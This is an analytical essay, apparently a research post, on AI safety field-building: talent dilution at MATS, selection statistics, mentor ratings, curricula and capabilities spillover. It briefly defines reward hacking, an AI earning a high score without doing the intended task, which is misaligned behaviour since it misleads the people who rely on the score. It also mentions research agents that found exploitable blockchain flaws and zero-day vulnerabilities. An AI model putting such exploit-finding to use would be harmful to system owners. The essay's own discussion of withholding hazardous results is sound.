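For years the field avoided publicity, partly because it feared starting a race. According to Transformer, this fear wasn't paranoid in hindsight, given the effect of Bostrom's book. Some of the same people now want as large an audience as possible. MIRI's Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for general readers, and in February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices.

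The commentator Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, expects a popular movement to do more harm than good. Most of the harm he describes would count in the formula's last term, for effects on ideas, publicity and culture. He argues that a mass movement needs a simple, fixed demand, but useful AI policies change with the technology. He thinks a movement formed around pausing at the level of GPT-4, for example, would now have an unworkable demand.

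Progress on AI risk is also hard to see. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can check whether deaths are falling, but no such number exists for the risk of extinction. Leicht therefore expects more familiar causes, such as opposition to technology companies or concern for the environment, to take over the movement.

Leicht also worries that a funded campaign would make genuine public concern look artificial. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. He thinks public opposition helped because politicians believed it was real. If the same donors pay for protesters and policy researchers, opponents can also blame the researchers for whatever the protesters do. He would prefer separate groups with narrow causes, such as artists concerned about copyright.

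Transformer describes two incidents that give some support to his fear of guilt by association. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new head of public engagement, John Sherman, after about two weeks, when clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI labs. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on the online forum of the protest group PauseAI, which condemned the attack.

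Transformer draws a different lesson from the attack, arguing that political organising gives angry people a better outlet and that the climate movement grew very large without comparable violence against oil executives. Public anger about AI exists whether or not safety advocates organise it. In an NBC News poll, voters viewed AI more negatively on balance than they viewed ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

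Existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll by Seismic. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will pass AI laws anyway and that organised groups will shape them. He thinks safety advocates need allies who care about jobs, surveillance or children. The existing movement is small. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people.

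Leicht has the better argument about message discipline, and McCoy about political power. Popular outreach may cause less capabilities spillover than the expert advocacy Leicht prefers. A parent who hears that AI threatens her children's jobs is unlikely to found a frontier company. Students, engineers and investors who hear that AI will soon be the most powerful technology in history are much more likely to help build it, and they are the people university groups and technical workshops try to reach.

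A survey could measure this effect by asking researchers on pretraining teams Coefficient Giving's question about career influences. Their answers would show how many first became interested in AI through a safety book, talk or workshop.

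## Rapid growth and the quality of the field

A program whose alumni all go into safety work can still do harm if it makes the safety field worse at its job. This worry about dilution concerns v, the value of each safety worker in the formula for net effect, and it extends to people who were in the field before the newcomers came. Fast growth could lower v in four ways, each of which needs different evidence:

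1. Average skill falls because programs take less able people to fill their places.
2. Newcomers care less about catastrophic risk, even if they are just as able.
3. Newcomers outnumber the people who could teach them, so the field loses knowledge its early members shared.
4. Applicants learn to imitate what selectors want, so selectors can no longer tell who is good.

Newcomers can lower a field's average skill without harming it, since a weaker researcher may still add something. They do harm when they reduce other people's output by more than they add. Suppose a senior researcher does 3 units of useful work a year alone. If she spends half her time supervising four juniors who do 0.5 units each, the group produces 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 units. If she spends that time on six weaker juniors who do 0.2 units each, the group produces 2.7 units, less than she would produce alone.

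Weaker concern about risk has the most direct link to capabilities spillover. Someone who came to AI safety mainly for interesting machine-learning problems has less reason to turn down a job on a pretraining team.

### How quickly newcomers become the majority

If a field of N people has grown by a fraction g every year, it had N/(1 + g)^T people T years ago. If nobody has left, everyone else joined since then:

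> share who joined within the last T years = 1 − (1 + g)^(−T)

Kidd put the growth in working AI safety researchers at 25 percent a year, close to McAleese's 21 percent for technical staff. At 25 percent growth, 36 percent of the field has joined within the past two years. If the field doubles every year, the share is 75 percent.

| Growth per year | Share who joined within two years | Newcomers per more experienced person |
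|---|---|---|
| 21% | 32% | 0.5 |
| 25% | 36% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 56% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 75% | 3 |

Departures make the problem worse. If a tenth of the people in the field leave every year and it still grows by 25 percent a year, newcomers make up 48 percent of it instead of 36 percent.

Whether 0.6 newcomers per experienced person is too many depends on how many experienced people can teach. If one in five can, and each can supervise five newcomers, the field can supervise one newcomer per experienced person. It reaches that limit at an annual growth rate g of about 41 percent, where (1 + g)² = 2. By McAleese's and Kidd's figures, the field is still growing more slowly than that. But if it really grew from 1,100 people to more than 2,000 between September 2025 and October 2026, roughly half its members have only about a year's experience.

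A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* compared the danger of rapid growth to the "Eternal September" of the 1990s, when new users began joining the discussion network Usenet faster than existing users could teach them its customs. The commenter thought selective fellowships would suffer even if they kept their own standards high, because future fellows spend their early months in local groups, where they need good peers to develop, and because the best people may care more about a field's average talent than its size.

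Kidd responds to such fears by pointing to frontier AI companies, which have grown two- to threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution. By the same formula, 75 to 89 percent of their staff would have less than two years' experience, and they still build better models every few months. But a company can quickly measure whether a new model works. AI safety gets much poorer feedback, so a large group of newcomers could work on the wrong problem for years without noticing. Another commenter compared the field with investment banks and trading firms, which cope with large numbers of ambitious applicants, and pointed out the same weakness in the comparison.

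### The 2022 memo and the Lightcone office

Kidd traces the field's suspicion of growth partly to an influential 2022 memo, whose author he doesn't name. By his account, the memo opposed "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the field's quality. He thinks grantmakers also held back the growth of young organisations, sometimes deliberately.

Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, had similar fears. Lightcone runs the forum LessWrong and at the time also ran a shared office in Berkeley used by about 500 to 600 people. In October 2022 he wrote that he worried much field-building, including his own, was doing net harm. Many people in alignment had told him they found it hard to think clearly in the community, and several promising researchers wanted to keep their distance from it. He also thought the field was adopting machine learning's status hierarchy, which made people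 feel they needed cutting-edge technical knowledge to be entitled to contribute.

In the same message, Habryka suspected himself of rationalising. He wrote that people who feel alienated as their surroundings become more professional often invent sophisticated reasons for preferring the old ways. His complaint about quality therefore deserves some caution.

His colleague Ben Pace thought Lightcone had invested far too much in people it hardly knew, since MATS fellows had used the office for two and a half months. He would have preferred to meet them at a four-day workshop and then support a few of the best. Lightcone closed the office in March 2023. Dilution was one reason. Another was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor, which had shaken Habryka's trust in the whole community.

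MATS accepted part of the argument two months later. It agreed that rapid growth was risky if advanced AI was still a long way off, because careful, sequential work would then be wiser, but it expected advanced AI sooner than that. It had also begun advertising more widely, on Twitter and a popular AI safety video channel, and expected this to lower the average quality of applicants somewhat.

### Habryka and Kidd on MATS fellows

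The two men argued about it in late 2025, below Kidd's essay. Kidd had written that he did not really understand the worry about dilution. If outreach brought in many weak people, he argued, funders and later-stage programs could keep their standards high, and forums could make poor posts less visible. As a last resort, funders could slow growth by giving less. He also doubted that growth would necessarily lower average quality, because most smart people still work on something else. Even if it did, he expected a larger field to achieve more in total.

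Habryka, who also accused the field of shoveling talent into frontier companies, answered that standards are not so easy to keep. He said that rejected people who feel the field owes them a place will work to get in anyway, and that some may try to weaken the field's judgment. He gave the example of elite universities, which face pressure to lower their admission standards and inflate grades. Kidd replied that he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants and that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years.

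This astonished Habryka, who found it "very very obvious" that the quality of the median participant had fallen continuously over the last few cohorts. He had assumed that MATS knew this and accepted it so that it could run larger cohorts. By the end of a program, he said, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk, and they lost interest when anyone raised strategy. He granted that they might be better machine-learning researchers than the early fellows, but considered them worse contributors to the field.

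Kidd responded that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33 percent in 2022 to 4.3 percent in 2025, and its acceptance rate for mentors from 100 to 27 percent. He said that measures of fellows' technical ability, such as mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on the coding test CodeSignal, had "consistently increased". From his own experience, he thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong. But he agreed that the average fellow now spent much more time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than three years earlier. He considered this a good thing. He said MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but fellows had shown little interest.

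He also conceded that a smaller fraction of fellows seemed to have a strong talent for creating new lines of research, though he thought their number had generally risen as cohorts grew. This fits his view that the total matters more than the average. But most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed around the same time expected people with this talent to become more valuable within two years.

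Habryka saw the falling acceptance rate as part of the problem, since more competition gives applicants more reason to game the selection. He took the mentors' ratings more seriously but suspected they had risen because MATS now had more mentors who wanted only machine-learning skill. The companies hiring for that skill have the most money and prestige, so he expected MATS to drift towards supplying it. Kidd said this explanation of the ratings was basically correct and called it "a feature, not a bug".

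By this point they largely agreed that fellows had become technically stronger and less interested in strategy. They disagreed about whether this made the fellows better safety researchers. A MATS mentor argued that concern about existential risk was a poor criterion for technical researchers, and that a deep wish to understand how intelligence works mattered more. Habryka answered that he had been thinking of people he would hire at Lightcone, and that he felt "a lot less strongly" about the field as a whole.

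They did not settle how many fellows can explain the risk. Neither offered more than personal impressions of this, and a mentor who meets a few fellows in one office could easily be wrong about the other hundred.

### Why a lower acceptance rate does not settle it

An acceptance rate is the number of places divided by the number of applicants, so it can fall while the average quality of the people admitted also falls. Suppose a program has 100 places and a test passed by 80 percent of strong applicants and 20 percent of weak ones. It fills its places at random from those who pass.

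| | Applicants | Strong applicants | Strong who pass | Weak who pass | Acceptance rate | Strong share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cohort | 300 | 150 | 120 | 30 | 33% | 80% |
| Later cohort | 2,400 | 240 | 192 | 432 | 4% | 31% |

The program had more strong applicants to choose from for the later cohort, but the number of weak applicants had grown much faster. A stricter test would help, but if it passed only 40 percent of strong applicants and 4 percent of weak ones, 53 percent of those admitted would be strong, still well below the early cohort's share. If half the later applicants had been strong, as before, Kidd's inference would hold, and the program would have improved with a stricter test.

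According to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of MATS applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20 percent in cohort six (summer 2024) to 28 percent in cohort nine (winter 2025–26). This is some evidence against a fall in average skill, but it doesn't show how much the applicants care about catastrophic risk.

Mentors' ratings are more direct evidence, and they have risen less steadily than Kidd suggested. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives the averages on a ten-point scale:

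| MATS cohort | Fellows rated | Mean rating | Share rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

When Kidd wrote, cohort nine had not begun and the latest rating was slightly lower than cohort six's, though he may also have had earlier cohorts in mind. Cohort nine was rated higher. The ratings don't show the continuous decline that Habryka described either, but mentors may judge fellows against their peers. If so, the average would stay near 7 whether the fellows were getting better or worse.

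The argument was about the difference between skill and concern about risk, which are hard to separate in the mentors' ratings. Mentors score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single underlying factor explained 60 to 69 percent of the variation in these scores. A mentor impressed by a fellow's experiments apparently tends to give that fellow high marks for everything, including commitment.

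Scores on the CodeSignal test are weaker support for Kidd, because they barely correlate with how well mentors later rate fellows. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 for cohorts seven, eight and nine. Yet the scores predicted admission quite well. A randomly chosen accepted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78 percent of the time.

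In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to receive somewhat lower marks for commitment to the mission, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.33. Selection alone could produce this pattern, though Habryka might see it as confirmation of his view. An applicant with a poor coding score needs some other strength to get in, such as strong commitment. Among those admitted, weak coders would then tend to be more committed than strong coders, even if the two traits were unrelated among applicants.

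### A fellow who attended twice

In the same discussion, a fellow who took part in both the fourth cohort (summer 2023) and the eighth (summer 2025) guessed that quality had gone down slightly. The fellow said that the eighth cohort had excellent people but fewer who were truly impressive, and that the fourth also had more who were "very incompetent".

So selection may have removed some of the most original fellows along with the weakest. This can raise the median fellow's output while lowering the cohort's total. In a hypothetical cohort of ten, four fellows achieve nothing, five achieve 1 unit each and one achieves 50. In a later cohort, all ten achieve 2. The median doubles from 1 to 2, but the total falls from 55 to 20. If research careers are as unequal as earlier examples suggested, average ratings could miss most of a cohort's contribution.

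The fellow's memories of how concerned people were about risk partly support each side. Some people in the eighth cohort seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but most were very concerned. In a poll the fellow ran, a significant minority had apparently ordered Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before it came out. If the fellow is right, Habryka's "half" is an exaggeration, but the change he described is real.

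The fellow's explanation was that many early participants had been interested in AI safety for years and were waiting for something like MATS. They applied as soon as they could, which left fewer such people for each later cohort. If so, the decline could happen at any well-run program and would not show that its staff had become careless. The evidence for a decline is also only one person's impression of two cohorts, and the fellow may have been harder to impress the second time, with two more years of experience.

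### Short projects and publications

A fellowship of about three months favors projects that a newcomer can finish in that time. At the poster session of a recent MATS cohort, the mentor who wanted deeper researchers found that fellows had settled for "shallow" investigations in a large majority of projects. The mentor had spent most of a three-month internship in 2017 sitting and thinking about AI safety. The internship produced a few blog posts and nothing that would have impressed an employer, but the mentor believes it encouraged deeper thinking later.

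Fellows have good reason to prefer visible results. At the end of the summer 2023 program, 75 percent of fellows told MATS that their publication record was an obstacle to a career in alignment, and more than 60 percent of the following cohort said the same. Programs also advertise finished projects. Anthropic, for example, describes some of its fellows' findings and links to a full list of their projects.

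Applicants face this pressure before the fellowship begins. MATS calls its reviewers' question about publications its most consistent signal across cohorts. Another commenter on Kidd's essay, an applicant with no doctorate or coding skills, looked for a mentor who would supervise open-ended thinking but found that most mentors wanted to test very specific hypotheses.

Finished papers give employers less information than they seem to. Several organisations told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to show whether someone can do research independently or works well only under close supervision. But unfinished thinking is even harder for outsiders to judge, and a newcomer who has never completed an experiment may be fooling herself about her ideas. The mentor has since chosen fellows who seem happy to think for the whole program without producing much. It would be useful to know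 whether they do better later.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests a different problem, that the field built its own intellectual community outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its faults. If so, pressure to publish could improve quality, provided fellows submit their work to critical outsiders instead of posting it for colleagues who share their assumptions.

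### Concentration on a few topics

When many newcomers learn from a limited group of mentors, they take up the mentors' topics. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* sorts 34 of the program's experimental research groups from summer 2026 by subject. Thirteen worked on AI control and oversight, 11 on testing for dangerous capabilities, 8 on interpretability, 2 on security and 1 on something else, with one group counted under two headings. Control and capability testing together made up about 70 percent of the groups.

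These counts leave out theory and policy. They also understate interpretability because they leave out the fellows of Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in that area who selects people separately.

Popular topics at MATS change quickly. In summer 2023, about a third of final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations and a fifth involved interpretability. In the next cohort, interpretability featured in 52 percent of presentations, and MATS planned to move away from its "interpretability dominance". Projects and presentations are not strictly comparable, but the changes suggest that MATS can change its mix of topics when it wants to.

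MATS cannot support everyone who wants to mentor. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have 80 places. It chooses mentors based on experts' opinions of different research directions. Kidd said that MATS deliberately includes some mentors for diversity and puts people who disagree with one another on the selection committee, though he admitted that any committee brings some bias.

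One commenter accused MATS of dropping the mentors who worked on the real technical problems of alignment and replacing them with people working on "useless but easy" ones. Kidd answered that this referred to two mentors, that the decision had been hard and that he had offered both help with hiring. The commenter then called MATS the best-run organisation they had encountered, but still held that it shouldn't leave such judgments to committees.

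Some concentration is probably useful, because people working on the same problem can check each other's results. It becomes dangerous if the mentors share a mistake. Doubling the number of fellows under the same kinds of mentors would then double the work on the mistaken approach but barely increase the chance of discovering the mistake.

### More applicants than posts

According to Kidd, applications to MATS grow 80% a year, while the number of people working in AI safety research grows only 25%. The number of applicants per post therefore grows 44% a year (1.8/1.25 = 1.44), doubling in about two years and tripling in about three.

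By MATS's own counts, completed applications grew more slowly, from 1,184 in summer 2024 to 1,454 a year later and 2,210 in summer 2026, an average of 37 percent a year. At that rate, the number of applicants per post would rise by only about 10 percent a year. The true rate is uncertain because Kidd may have counted everyone who started an application, and MATS changed its process in 2026. MATS made about 120 offers in summer 2026, accepting roughly 5 percent of applicants.

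The growing gap makes imitation more worthwhile. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes spending about 17 hours on a single application. MATS and Astra accept the same coding-test score and references, which saves applicants time but also means that practising for one test helps with both applications. If 2,000 people each spent 17 hours, that would take about 18 years of full-time work, most of it on applications that fail.

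Applicants can prepare even for questions about their motives. In summer 2026, MATS asked applicants to rank AI risks and compared their answers with a reference ordering. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors shortlisted 15.1 percent of the fifth of applicants whose rankings matched it best and 3.8 percent of the fifth whose rankings matched it worst. The question may well identify people who have thought about the risks, but it would also favor someone who had spent an evening learning which order people in the field prefer.

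Repeat applicants to MATS did better than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them passed the early stages. MATS could not tell whether they had become better researchers or just better at applying. Application data explained only 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, so someone skilled at imitating a promising researcher could still be admitted.

### Measurements that would decide between them

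Habryka asked for mentors' ratings broken down by mentor, which would show whether fellows improved or MATS recruited more generous judges. Suppose a mentor's average rating falls from 7.0 to 6.8 between two cohorts, while a new mentor with the same number of fellows gives an average of 8.2. The overall mean rises to 7.5, even though the only mentor who saw both cohorts rated the later one lower. MATS could check for this by comparing ratings only from mentors who taught in several cohorts. Ratings vary so much between fellows that reliably detecting a fall of 0.3 points would take more than 200 fellows in each period, so MATS would need to pool several cohorts.

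Mentors' standards can also drift over time. A panel could check for this by rating research plans from different years together, without knowing their dates. Habryka and Kidd could each choose half the panel. Recent fellows have much better AI tools, so the panel should judge the choice of question separately from the quality of the code and writing.

The claim that half the fellows can't explain the risk is the easiest to test. The fellow who attended twice suggested a test, taken without internet access, with questions such as why a system trained by trial and error might come to seek power. MATS could give it to 40 randomly chosen fellows at the end of each program. About 20 would fail if Habryka is right, but only about 4 if the true rate is 10 percent. Fellows would have little reason to prepare if the results were anonymous and didn't affect their careers.

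Recording the test results under code numbers would also let MATS compare them with the jobs fellows hold two or three years later. If fellows who failed were no more likely than those who passed to join capabilities teams, and did equally good safety work, weaker concern about risk would matter much less than Habryka fears.

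## Admissions, curriculum and placement choices that limit spillover

If fellows who care less about risk join capabilities teams more often, a program can screen them out, teach them differently or help them into other jobs. Each of these safeguards may also lose the program some safety researchers. In the worked example, the program added 24 safety workers and 5 capabilities workers. A safeguard that kept all 5 out of capabilities would be worthwhile only if the program lost fewer than 5/R safety workers, where R is the break-even ratio. With MATS's ratio of between 5 and 10, that is less than one safety worker. With a ratio of 1, the program could lose four and the safeguard would still be worthwhile.

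In 2023 a commenter told MATS that every measure it took against spillover was counterproductive. If the break-even ratio is high, restrictions on what alumni do could well be counterproductive. Strict admissions sacrifice less, because a popular program can give the place to someone else. If the next applicant would do 90 percent as much good, turning away a promising safety researcher loses only a tenth of her contribution.

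### Advertising and required reading

In 2023 MATS advertised mainly within the AI safety community, where most people had already met the arguments about catastrophic risk. This kept out many people who just wanted to work in AI, but it also missed experienced researchers in other fields. MATS admitted that it was counting on the community to reach senior people, which the community did not seem to be doing. About 10 percent of its fellows were postdoctoral researchers, and it wanted more.

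MATS now advertises much more broadly. In June 2026 it posted to a mailing list for discrete mathematics and algorithms (MATS, 2026), and that year it also wrote to a list for language researchers. Between them, the two messages offered a stipend, housing, meals and mentors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They could attract excellent people who would never have done safety work otherwise, but they could also introduce a graph theorist to frontier AI companies for the first time.

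The links in the June message are tagged with the mailing list's name, so MATS can probably count the applicants who came from that list. MATS could then compare the later careers of fellows from different channels to find out whether advertising to outsiders increases spillover.

Required reading is meant to ensure that people understand why AI might be dangerous before they learn to build it. In 2023 MATS expected fellows to know the material in AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. It called this a barrier to entry that MLAB, an earlier bootcamp run by Redwood Research, had not imposed. For summer 2026, MATS described its ideal applicant as having similar knowledge but encouraged people who did not meet every criterion to apply, so the requirement seems to have become a preference.

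When selecting fellows, Sydney AI Safety gives more weight to knowledge of AI safety concepts than to completed courses. One of the best fellows in its original program had never completed an AI safety course. The fellowship expects applicants to know ideas such as instrumental convergence (the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and power) and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). It gives experts in a particular threat, such as biological weapons, some leeway on this.

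Applicants can easily read the arguments about AI risk, but knowing those arguments does not ensure that someone will act on them. Shane Legg and Dario Amodei knew them far better than most applicants do, and both later co-founded frontier AI companies.

### Stipends below industry pay

MATS once kept its stipends low as a deterrent, but it is now raising them. It paid $15,000 in summer 2026 and offers $19,200, plus free housing and food, for the cohort that starts in January 2027. The new stipend is equivalent to roughly $80,000 a year.

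AI companies still pay much more, but the difference may do little to deter applicants. Suppose an applicant gives up $20,000 by choosing MATS over an industry internship, and MATS raises her chance of getting a $350,000 job instead of a $150,000 one by 10 percentage points. On average, she would earn the $20,000 back in her first year of work.

There is little evidence that low pay selects for commitment, and it is more likely to deter people with children or debts, whatever their motives. Thirty percent of MATS alumni in the 2024 survey said they would have come without a stipend, but MATS did not report whether those alumni were less likely to end up on capabilities teams.

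### How much motivation counts against technical skill

In its 2023 account, MATS strongly emphasized motivation. It wanted people who hoped to reduce catastrophic risk, and its application required "earnest engagement" with difficult safety questions. The stated aim has hardly changed. In its current advice to applicants, MATS asks for people who are genuinely committed to alignment, security and governance and do not want "just a general career in AI". But most of its application tips concern research experience, coding and published work, which someone seeking a general AI career would also pursue.

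The process now measures skill much more formally than motivation. For the January 2027 cohort, an applicant to the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models, goes through these steps:

1. She writes two answers of about 200 to 600 words, names two referees and takes a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning.
2. If she advances, she takes one or two standard assessments of technical skill and research taste, meaning judgment about which questions are worth studying. The coding test lasts three to five hours.
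3. If she advances again, she applies to particular mentors, who may interview her or set their own tasks, and who rank the people they want.
4. MATS makes offers by matching the mentors' rankings with the applicants'.

The standard tests don't measure why she wants to do the work. Her written answers and referees may reveal it, and MATS can reject anyone who seems insincere. But the mentors' rankings largely decide who gets in, and Kidd has said that more and more mentors care mainly about how well a fellow carries out research. Motivation probably works as a minimum standard, and skill decides among those who meet it, though this is an inference because MATS has not published how much each part counts. Motivation may count for more in the other six tracks, which have no standard coding test.

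A participant in the debate over MATS's admissions pointed out that mentors are likely to be short-sighted, because they want someone who will finish this summer's project, even though the field needs people who will still be reducing risk years later. The participant thought MATS had so many applicants that it could choose highly committed people without giving up much technical skill.

In winter 2023–24, MATS mentors rated fellows' commitment to reducing AI risk. The median was 8 out of 10, and 85 percent of fellows scored at least 6. A score of 5 meant that a fellow was partly motivated but might switch focus entirely "if it became too personally inconvenient". According to MATS, mentors evaluated 56 fellows, so about eight probably scored 5 or lower. Of these low scorers, 63 percent had mentors at frontier companies, compared with 27 percent of the other fellows.

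A critic objected that many mentors had chosen to work at or closely with these companies, which made them poor judges of whether a fellow was drawn there by prestige. MATS replied that company mentors gave lower ratings, averaging 7.3 compared with 8.0 from other mentors. The critic thought it far more likely that the company mentors' fellows were less committed than that the mentors were stricter. MATS considered both explanations probable.

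Those ratings are now almost three years old. MATS could look up where the eight or so low scorers work and compare them with the rest of the cohort. The sample is too small to prove much, but if three of the eight were on pretraining teams and only one of the other 48 was, MATS would have a good reason to weigh motivation more heavily.

### Applicants already in machine learning

In 2023, MATS mentors usually picked people who were already working in machine learning. By January 2026, MATS described a machine-learning background as helpful but not required, and said that many successful fellows had come from mathematics, physics, policy research or security.

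Taking people from machine learning should reduce the number of capabilities workers a program adds. It may also reduce the number of safety workers it adds, because these people could more easily have found their own way into the field. An invented comparison of two cohorts of 100 shows how the effects can cancel:

| Fellows' background | In safety work | Added to safety by the program | In capabilities work | Added to capabilities by the program |
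|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 80 | 30%, or 24 | 10 | 20%, or 2 |
| Mathematics and physics | 80 | 60%, or 48 | 5 | 80%, or 4 |

Both cohorts add one capabilities worker for every 12 safety workers. The mathematicians and physicists have twice the net effect but also cause twice the spillover. The example leaves out people a program draws away from capabilities work, and counting them would favor recruiting from machine learning. A program therefore needs to know what both kinds of applicant would have done without it before treating either as the safer choice.

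### Research plans and strategy discussion

Once fellows arrive, MATS's main safeguard is a written plan. In 2023, each fellow had to submit this plan after the first month of the in-person phase. The plan had to name a threat model (an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe), explain how the project would make that catastrophe less likely, and list outputs and deadlines. Writing it probably takes a few days, but it may help a fellow notice early that a project would improve products without making anyone safer.

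Alumni graded the plans in winter 2023–24 and gave them a median of 76 out of 100. Fellows thought their ability to explain how research reduces risk had improved by 1.25 points out of 10, compared with 1.53 for the depth of their technical skills. These figures concern how well fellows argue for their projects, so they don't show whether anyone dropped a harmful one.

The plans can now affect a fellow's income. To get extension funding, a fellow needs a mentor's endorsement and a good result in a double-blind review of the program's milestones. The first milestone has been a project proposal or research plan.

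However, the OpenAI researchers who developed RLHF could have written an excellent plan, since they had a real problem, a sensible method and a path from current models to more capable ones. To foresee the spillover, a reviewer would have had to ask who else would want the method and what they would use it for. MATS did not list these among the questions a plan must answer, and adding them would take almost no effort.

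MATS has also tried to keep fellows from simply adopting their mentors' opinions. It invited speakers with opposing views, tried to house fellows with people from other research groups and advised them to "download but don't defer". Several fellows changed mentors when their interests diverged. Kidd acknowledged that the program's strategy workshops drew little interest.

In 2024 MATS planned a workshop on safety culture inside frontier companies. MATS took seriously the worry that young researchers who joined these companies might gradually change their values or find it hard to raise the alarm. Such a workshop addresses spillover more directly than a seminar on alignment theory, because it can cover what to do when a manager asks a safety researcher to help with a product.

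ARENA also had trouble with discussion. After its second bootcamp, in 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall conceded in *ARENA 2.0* that the reading groups had been less organised than they wanted. They planned to set weekly readings that matched the exercises, so that participants would, for example, discuss badly specified rewards while programming RLHF. This seems better than an optional evening session, because participants don't have to choose between strategy and engineering.

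### General engineering skills

ARENA's curriculum shows how hard it is to train safety researchers without also training engineers whom a capabilities team would want. The 2023 bootcamp had four main parts, followed by participants' own projects:

| Subject | Days |
|---|---|
| Basics of neural networks | 5 |
| Transformers, the design behind current language models, and interpretability | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning, including RLHF | 7 |
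| Training at scale, including how to spread one training run over many processors | 4 |

Interpretability is the only subject in the ARENA bootcamp that is mainly about safety. Training at scale, for example, is everyday work on a pretraining team. Most participants said they could not have learned about transformers or training at scale without ARENA. If they were right, the bootcamp gave them skills they would otherwise have lacked in whatever job they took next.

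O'Rourke and McDougall later decided to break up the material on training at scale and move the most important parts into other chapters, because participants had found it poorly structured. They did not mention spillover as a reason.

Soon after the bootcamp, recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic asked ARENA about promising participants. The organisers took this as a good sign. They also said they would consider it a success if many participants got jobs at "highly competitive labs", and did not distinguish safety teams from others. One participant joined an OpenAI team that tests for dangerous capabilities, which is safety work. Another reached the final round of interviews for a research engineering job at DeepMind, a title that could cover safety or non-safety work.

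Removing general engineering from the curriculum would take away skills that participants need for safety experiments. O'Rourke and McDougall considered lack of hands-on experience a massive obstacle to starting a career in AI safety. Removing it would also do little to limit spillover, since good engineering courses exist elsewhere. Programs could instead keep the skills and teach them through safety problems, and ARENA planned more work on adversarial training and scalable oversight. An engineer who learns reinforcement learning this way can still use it on a capabilities team, but she will have seen what safety researchers do with it.

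Careful admissions cannot control who uses published teaching material. ARENA puts its whole curriculum online, and by the time of the 2023 report more than 2,800 people had visited the site. Publishing helps people who can't come to London, including those who want to run similar courses elsewhere. It also lets anyone ARENA rejects for lack of commitment do the exercises.

### Publishing hazardous results

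A fellow's research can cause harm even if she never takes a capabilities job. Programs say much more about publishing results than about when to withhold them. Anthropic wants its fellows to produce public work such as a paper, and more than 65 percent have done so. MATS advertises its fellows' publications and citations. A fellow who keeps a dangerous result private has less to show the next employer.

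Some of this research is plainly hazardous. Anthropic's fellows built AI agents that found weaknesses worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts and discovered two zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that nobody has yet had a chance to fix. The project showed that automated attacks could already be profitable. Knowing this helps defenders, but it might also help attackers, depending on how much detail the fellows publish. MATS now also has a biosecurity track, and a dangerous biological method is harder to counter than a software flaw.

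A program could ask someone outside the project to review any result that might help an attacker or speed up AI training. The review would delay some papers. The program could also give fellows a confidential reference for work they had to withhold, so that caution did not hurt their careers.

### Extension funding and support for founders

Extension funding is meant to give newly trained researchers time to find a safety job, since those with no income may take the first job they are offered. MATS offers 6 to 12 months of further support after the initial 12 weeks. About 75 percent of fellows continue, and the extension accounts for about 60 percent of fellows' total time at MATS. MATS reported that fellows in the 2024 extension were very happy with it, though some had trouble with motivation and productivity.

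The need for this support may be growing. MATS now says that 75 percent of people who finished before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security, down from its earlier figure of 80 percent for those who finished before 2025. The categories differ slightly, but the drop may mean recent graduates are taking longer to find a safety job.

In 2026 MATS also launched a residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers with longer projects. MATS argues that foundational safety problems often take years of sustained work, which fits Soares's point that some research has to happen in sequence. Larkin lists annual salaries of $155,000 to $285,000 for up to 30 residents a year, and describes three tracks. One includes help finding a job, one supports long independent projects and one can lead to a new organisation.

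If all 30 stayed for a full year, their salaries would cost $4.7 million to $8.6 million in total. Salaries at that level, unlike fellowship stipends, could make it easy for good researchers to turn down frontier companies. Applications for the winter intake closed on 31 October 2026, so it is too early for results.

Longer funding could also just postpone spillover, since an extra year of research makes a fellow more attractive to a capabilities team. Only one fellow from the 2024 extension is known to have taken a technical job outside safety at a frontier company, which is too little evidence to tell whether this happens.

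Founders can create safety jobs outside the frontier companies. In 2024 MATS said alumni had found it hard to raise money for new organisations, and a commenter estimated that $300,000 would support a team of three for about nine months. Far more money is now coming into the field, so deciding whom to support will probably become harder than raising funds.

In 2023, MATS warned that bad "AI safety" projects might win over funders and the public while making AI easier to sell without making it safer, and said it did not want to help people found them. A program can screen for such projects by asking founders whether they expect to sell mainly to frontier companies. Apollo Research is good evidence that one alumnus can create many safety jobs, but one success doesn't show how often founder support backfires.

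### Policy and generalist tracks

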